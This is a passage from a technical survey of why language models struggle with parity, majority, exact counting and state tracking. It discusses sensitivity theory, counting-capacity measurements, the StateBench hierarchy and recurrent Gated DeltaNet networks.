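With a single missing fact and a tree of height 1, all the models were more than 80% accurate by both standards. With several missing facts and taller trees, accuracy fell sharply, and strong accuracy fell faster. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than an older Llama model. On small trees, they explained the observations almost every time but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Common errors included restating an observation as a hypothesis and ignoring a broader category that would have covered several cases.

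Unlike the earlier tasks, this one requires models to write out an explanation instead of predicting a label, and a model might predict well from a rule that it states clumsily. Practice on similar problems still helped, as the training-mixture account would suggest. On the taller trees, eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved strong accuracy, while examples with only the simplest trees made little difference. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on the task raised its strong accuracy by 11 percentage points on the smallest trees but only 1.5 on the tallest.

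## Parity, counting and state tracking in current language models

A language model can find the parity of a string by answering immediately, by reasoning in text and building on the intermediate results it writes, or by writing and running a program. Answering immediately leaves the whole calculation to the model's layers. The low-sensitivity bias affects immediate answers most directly, because writing out intermediate parities breaks one very sensitive function into steps that each depend on only two inputs. The same model can fail a task with one method and pass it with another.

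### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues used a shared set of 19 tasks to test seven theories of what transformers can do. Six are about expressivity. For example, one treats a transformer as a circuit with a fixed number of layers, and another, C-RASP, treats it as a small programming language in which a position can get information about earlier positions only by counting them. The seventh, Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory, is about learnability. It applies to nine of the tasks and predicts that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length.

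The researchers ran three experiments. First, they trained small four-layer transformers on each task at one input length, from 8 to 256, and tested them at the same length. Second, they trained on lengths of 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position encoding. Third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained models with reasoning switched off, so the models had to answer at once. For most tasks, a model passed if its score at the longest length covered at least 90% of the gap between the best constant answer's score and a perfect score. One successful run or pretrained model was enough to count as a pass.

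| Task | Sensitivity theory | Trained, same length | Trained, longer inputs | Pretrained, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | not hard | pass | pass | pass |
| Majority | not hard | pass | pass | fail |
| Parity | hard | fail | fail | fail |
| AND of 2 hidden positions | not hard | pass | pass | not tested |
| Parity of 2 hidden positions | not hard | pass | pass | not tested |
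| Symbol at a position named in the input | not hard | pass | not comparable | fail |
| AND of 2 positions named in the input | not hard | fail | not comparable | fail |
| Parity of 2 positions named in the input | not hard | fail | not comparable | fail |
| Adding two binary numbers | not hard | fail | fail | fail |
| Correct predictions | | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

The theory predicted that only parity would be hard, and this was right in all three experiments. Its errors were all on tasks it does not rule out, and low sensitivity does not guarantee that a task will be easy. However, the scores are weak evidence for any of the theories. For the 17 tasks that the pretrained models attempted, predicting "hard" every time would have been right 15 times, while the most accurate theory, C-RASP, was right 12 times.

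The small transformers failed to fit the training data for parity, labelling only 50% to 59% of the 65,536 8-bit examples correctly. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times, and a lookup table with 256 entries would have been enough. The sharpness theorem describes long strings, so it cannot explain a failure at this length. The short training budget of 2,048 steps is probably part of the reason, since transformers in earlier experiments learned parity on 20 bits or more. Some expressivity theories also predict that parity is hard, but for the wrong reason, since the main obstacle is optimisation.

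The transformers are counted as passing sparse parity, but at 64 bits and above only rare runs succeeded. They also never learned the parity of two positions named in the input, although only two bits matter there too. Looking up two positions and then combining them was much harder than combining two fixed positions, and sensitivity does not capture this difference.

None of the five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) passed on parity or majority at 128 bits when answering immediately. Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with a medium amount of reasoning, and it solved most tasks up to length 128. The exceptions they list are binary addition, the AND of three named positions, and a bracket-matching task with an awkward answer format, but not parity or majority. Since the model and prompts stayed the same, the written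 reasoning made the difference. This result covers only one model, and 128 bits is still short.

### Why majority is a useful test

All five pretrained models failed at majority, and sensitivity does not explain why. At 128 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 9, compared with 128 for parity, so it should be much easier than parity if sensitivity decided what language models can do. The architecture is not the obstacle either, because small transformers learn majority and can generalize from 32 to 256 bits.

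The pass mark of about 95% helps explain why. About 7% of random 128-bit strings have exactly 64 ones, and another 7% have 63. Ties count as 1, so these two groups have different correct answers even though their counts differ by only one. A model that guessed on these strings and was right on all the others would be 93% accurate, which is too low to pass. At this length, the majority task is therefore close to a test of exact counting.

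Majority is also very sensitive at these nearly balanced strings. If all the errors fell on them, sensitivity at individual strings would predict where the models fail. This would not be evidence of a bias towards insensitive functions, because any method that counts imprecisely would fail on the same strings.

Checking whether all the bits are 1 provides a stronger objection to explaining difficulty by average sensitivity. The task's average sensitivity is close to 0 on uniformly random strings, but the answer for those strings is almost always no, so Altabaa and colleagues made half of the test strings all ones. Flipping any bit of an all-ones string changes the answer, so the average sensitivity on the 128-bit test strings is about 64, seven times majority's. At least one pretrained model still solved the task at once. The task only requires finding a 0 if there is one, whereas majority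 requires combining information from every position. For pretrained models, that difference seems to matter more than average sensitivity.

### Where exact counting breaks

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured exact counting in 205 language models. They asked each model how many times a letter appears in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", starting with one letter and adding one more each time. The model had to reply with a single number and could not use tools.

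A model's counting capacity is the length at which it stops being right most of the time. To find it, Dai and Fan divide the record of right and wrong answers at a length τ. They choose the τ that makes the record most probable when the model is right at a rate p₁ up to τ and p₂ beyond it, with

p₁ > ½ > p₂.

This prevents a single error from determining the capacity. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly again at a later length after its first error.

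Every model whose limit could be determined eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, and five repeat measurements near that length gave values between 328 and 341. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold from the oldest group of models to the newest, while maximum context length grew about 80-fold.

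The symbols used to write a sequence can greatly affect how far a model counts. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's count from 370 to 42. The comparison covered 16 models, not including Fable 5, and 11 ways of writing the sequence. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the symbols alone for 6%. The rest came from particular combinations of model and symbols, and from noise.

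The number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation within each model, so longer token sequences do not explain these shifts. For one model, section signs added only a tenth of a token per item but cut capacity by three quarters. Familiarity with the format is a more plausible explanation, though Dai and Fan did not test it. If sensitivity alone set the limit, it would be the same for every symbol, since the function is identical.

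Reasoning in text did not help much either. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that when every item looks the same, a model cannot link its notes to a place in the sequence, so after writing "100 so far" it cannot tell where to resume. By contrast, a dozen consecutive bits usually identify a place in a random 128-bit string, which may be why GPT-5 could compute parity by reasoning.

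A second task supports this explanation. The models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, with the objects involved named in each swap. With reasoning, 12 of 13 models could follow a longer series, and the median increase was 4.6-fold, but their counting capacity rose by only 7%.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before answering, gave 47 wrong answers on counts beyond its capacity, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, at lengths up to 479. A bias towards insensitive functions would instead make the last digit fail first, because it changes with every added item, while the hundreds digit changes only once per hundred items. The model may be counting in groups and losing a group of 100 in its reasoning.

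Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open-weight models that were answering immediately. A linear decoder could read the number of items from early layers, and 69% to 96% of its rounded answers were exactly right. When the count exceeded a model's capacity, the number decoded from early layers still rose with the true count, though more weakly, while the number decoded from the last layer fell. The models therefore kept some information about the count but failed to turn it into the right answer.

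Counting capacity may be related to how long a task a model can complete, as measured by METR's time horizon. The two had a partial correlation of 0.74 after controlling for general capability, but this result came from 24 models and a search through 66 benchmarks. Dai and Fan do not claim that counting is necessary for long tasks.

### Errors that differ between models

Models that answer without reasoning first can also miscount short lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. One of the seven, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before it answered. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

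The models' wrong answers followed different patterns. Two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number for lists of odd length. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11. OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's were too low. Models in the same family did not always follow the same pattern, as Gemma 2 9B did not lean towards even numbers like the larger Gemma.

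Training explains the differences between the seven models better than a low-sensitivity bias built into the architecture. All seven are transformers, so an architectural bias should affect them in similar ways. Qwen's base models already did better on even lengths, and instruction tuning widened the gap. Rounding to even numbers does still resemble a low-sensitivity bias, because the answer then changes only with every second item.

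Every model counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the idea that splitting items into more tokens is enough to make counting harder. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the test does not rule out tokenization as a cause of some of the errors.

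As in Dai and Fan's experiments, the models often had the right count internally. When a model answered wrongly, a linear decoder still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair the errors by rescaling the output of one late feedforward network. This fixed 20% to 25% of the failures on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake, so similar errors can have different causes inside the network. Across all lists, the rescaling introduced more errors in Qwen's answers than it fixed.

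### Copying the data into a program

A one-line program can compute parity, majority or a count for input of any length. A model that can run code therefore only needs to write that line and give the program the right data, though it can still get the data wrong.

Dai and Fan tested this step by asking two models to copy the sequence exactly into a tool call. Both succeeded up to a few hundred items, somewhat beyond their counting capacity, and then made the same kinds of error as in counting. The tool only recorded the copy and did not count anything, but the result suggests that code would raise the limit only moderately if the model had to retype a sequence of identical items. The copying limit would disappear if the program could read the original from a file.

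### Running totals

Many practical tasks require state tracking, which means following values as they change. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was given the scores of three people and a list of changes, such as "Leo loses 3 points" or "Carol gives 2 points to Leo", and had to report one person's final score.

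The models correctly answered 31.7% of the questions with 3 to 7 changes when limited to 16 tokens, and 88.0% when asked to write out their steps and allowed 512 tokens. They got 84.9% of single arithmetic steps right when answering immediately, so arithmetic alone was not the main difficulty. Most of the improvement came from the changed instructions rather than the higher token limit.

When the models answered immediately, accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, from 44.4% with 3 changes to 0.8% with 100, and no model exceeded 10% with 50 or more. The answer format affected some scores on the longer lists, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of tokens on every one. But most answers to lists of 100 changes were correctly formatted but wrong.

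Accuracy also depended on how many changes affected the person in the question:

| Changes to that person's score | Accuracy when answering at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 32.2% |
| 3 | 21.5% |
| 4 or more | 18.2% |

Only these changes can alter the answer, so their number roughly measures each question's sensitivity. The pattern is consistent with models having difficulty with sensitive functions, although longer lists also tend to contain more relevant changes.

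The models did much better when each update replaced the old value, correctly answering 90.0% of questions about colours, locations or statuses after the same numbers of updates. An earlier update no longer matters once a later one has replaced it. The answers were also words instead of numbers, so the two tasks differ in more than sensitivity.

### Four levels of state tracking

The difference between replacing a value and adding to it is central to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). The paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. Each level corresponds to a kind of assignment in a computer program:

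| Level | Typical assignment | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | let x = 4 | sets a value that never changes |
| Aperiodic | x = 4, and later x = 2 | replaces the old value |
| Soluble | x = x + 5 | changes a value by an amount |
| General finite | (x, y) = (y, x) | swaps two variables |

Parity is at the soluble level. A program can compute it by starting with x = 0 and running x = (x + 1) mod 2 for every 1 in the string. Majority is outside the hierarchy because it needs a count that can grow with the input, and the hierarchy covers only systems with a fixed number of states.

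The names come from algebra. In an aperiodic system, repeating an update eventually has no further effect, as when x is set to 2 a second time. A periodic system has an update that keeps cycling, as parity does by alternating between 0 and 1. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved a theorem that shows how to build every finite system from simple parts. Soluble systems need only parts that overwrite a value and parts that count in a cycle of prime length. Swaps of up to four objects are soluble, but swapping five or more requires a more complex kind of part.

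In an aperiodic task, later assignments overwrite earlier ones, so the share of updates that can change the answer shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. In a periodic task, average sensitivity grows in proportion to length. Hahn and Rofin's theory, which is based on sensitivity, therefore separates the second level of the hierarchy from the third.

StateBench's own data show the same divide. The median share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result was 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic sequences, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general finite ones.

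They made the same measurement on short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and found peaks at very low and very high sensitivity. They conclude that periodic state tracking matters for real code. The high peak is weak evidence for this, because the link between sensitivity and periodicity concerns what happens as sequences grow. In a short function where each line uses the result of the previous one, every step can affect the output even if the state doesn't cycle.

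The hierarchy also shows which tasks a transformer can express. An idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length can provably solve every soluble task. It solves parity by using averaging to count the ones, then finding the remainder after division by 2. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, the same transformer cannot solve any non-soluble task at the general finite level. Fixed precision is much more limiting and, in one standard model, allows only r-trivial tasks. Whether a transformer can solve parity in theory therefore depends on how the theory treats precision.

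### Recurrent networks on the same tasks

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that some recent language models combine with attention. Its state is a matrix S. For each token, the network computes a key k of length 1, a value v, and two numbers α and β, then updates the state:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ.

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state the network keeps. The bracket multiplies the value stored under the key k by 1 − β, and the last term adds the new value. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one, as in x = 2. With β = 2 and v = 0, the stored value changes sign. A network that does this for every 1 and leaves its state unchanged for every 0 tracks parity with the sign of the stored value.

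Many versions limit β to at most 1, so 1 − β is never negative. Earlier work proved that such a network cannot track parity in exact arithmetic, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that rounding makes it possible. If the network stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds every product, one fixed update turns the pair (9/25, 8/25) into (10/25, 7/25). Repeating the update restores the original pair, so the network can alternate between two states, as parity requires.

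The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters directly on StateBench, using sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, and tested them on up to 64,000:

| Network | r-trivial and aperiodic | Soluble | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encoding | fails just beyond training lengths | fails beyond training lengths | not fully learned |
| Transformer with rotary positions | works to about 10 times training length | fails beyond training lengths | not fully learned |
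| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | works at all lengths | works at all lengths | fails just beyond training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | works at all lengths | works at all lengths | works to about 10 times training length |

Models that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

Sensitivity cannot explain all of the transformers' failures. They failed on long sequences even at the r-trivial level, where sensitivity is very low, which suggests a problem with length. Sensitivity also cannot explain why general finite sequences were harder than soluble ones, since the two have almost the same measured sensitivity. Limited expressivity could explain that difference, but only sequences with 8 or 16 variables strictly need the highest level, because swaps among 2 or 4 variables are soluble. Separate results for each number of variables would help distinguish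 limited expressivity from difficulty in training.

Within the general finite level, models did make more errors on more sensitive sequences. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity slightly helped transformers with rotary positions but made almost no difference to the other networks.

### Pretrained and frontier models on long sequences

Models trained only on ordinary text and code did worse on StateBench. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, a transformer and a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet, scored about 90% on aperiodic sequences. On general finite sequences, both scored at chance at every length, even though networks with the same recurrent part learned such sequences when trained on them directly. The training data must therefore matter as well as the architecture.

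Wording also had a large effect. The researchers wrote each sequence in six ways, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and a style copied from RULER, a long-context test. Small models scored near-perfectly on r-trivial sequences in the RULER style but close to chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet instructions. The underlying function is the same in both versions, so its sensitivity cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the models were more familiar with one of the formats.

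The frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. They all did well on r-trivial and aperiodic sequences, but on soluble and general finite sequences their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The paper calls these reasoning models but does not report their reasoning or tool settings. The results therefore do not show how the models would do if they had to answer immediately, or if they could run code. A short program would solve every StateBench problem, so a model that could pass the text to an interpreter should not fail in this way.

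Length alone cannot explain the frontier results. All four versions of each problem came from the same sequence, with the same number of variables and the same assignment positions. The models handled long aperiodic sequences but not long soluble ones, as sensitivity predicts. Limited expressivity is a less likely explanation for the failures on soluble sequences, because a transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation.

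This pattern could arise without a bias in training, because a mistake is more likely to change the final answer in a sensitive task. Suppose a model reasons through 1,000 updates and has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each one. It completes only about 37% of sequences without an error. In a parity-like task, any error can make the final value wrong, whereas in an aperiodic task a later assignment usually overwrites the error. Sensitivity can therefore predict which long tasks a reasoning model fails even if the model has learned every step almost perfectly.

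The low-sensitivity bias remains the best explanation for transformers' failures when they must output the parity of a long string in one step. To test whether the bias also limits frontier models on StateBench, one could compare their accuracy on individual updates with their accuracy on whole sequences. If small errors at each update were enough to account for the failures on long sequences, the bias would not be needed to explain them.
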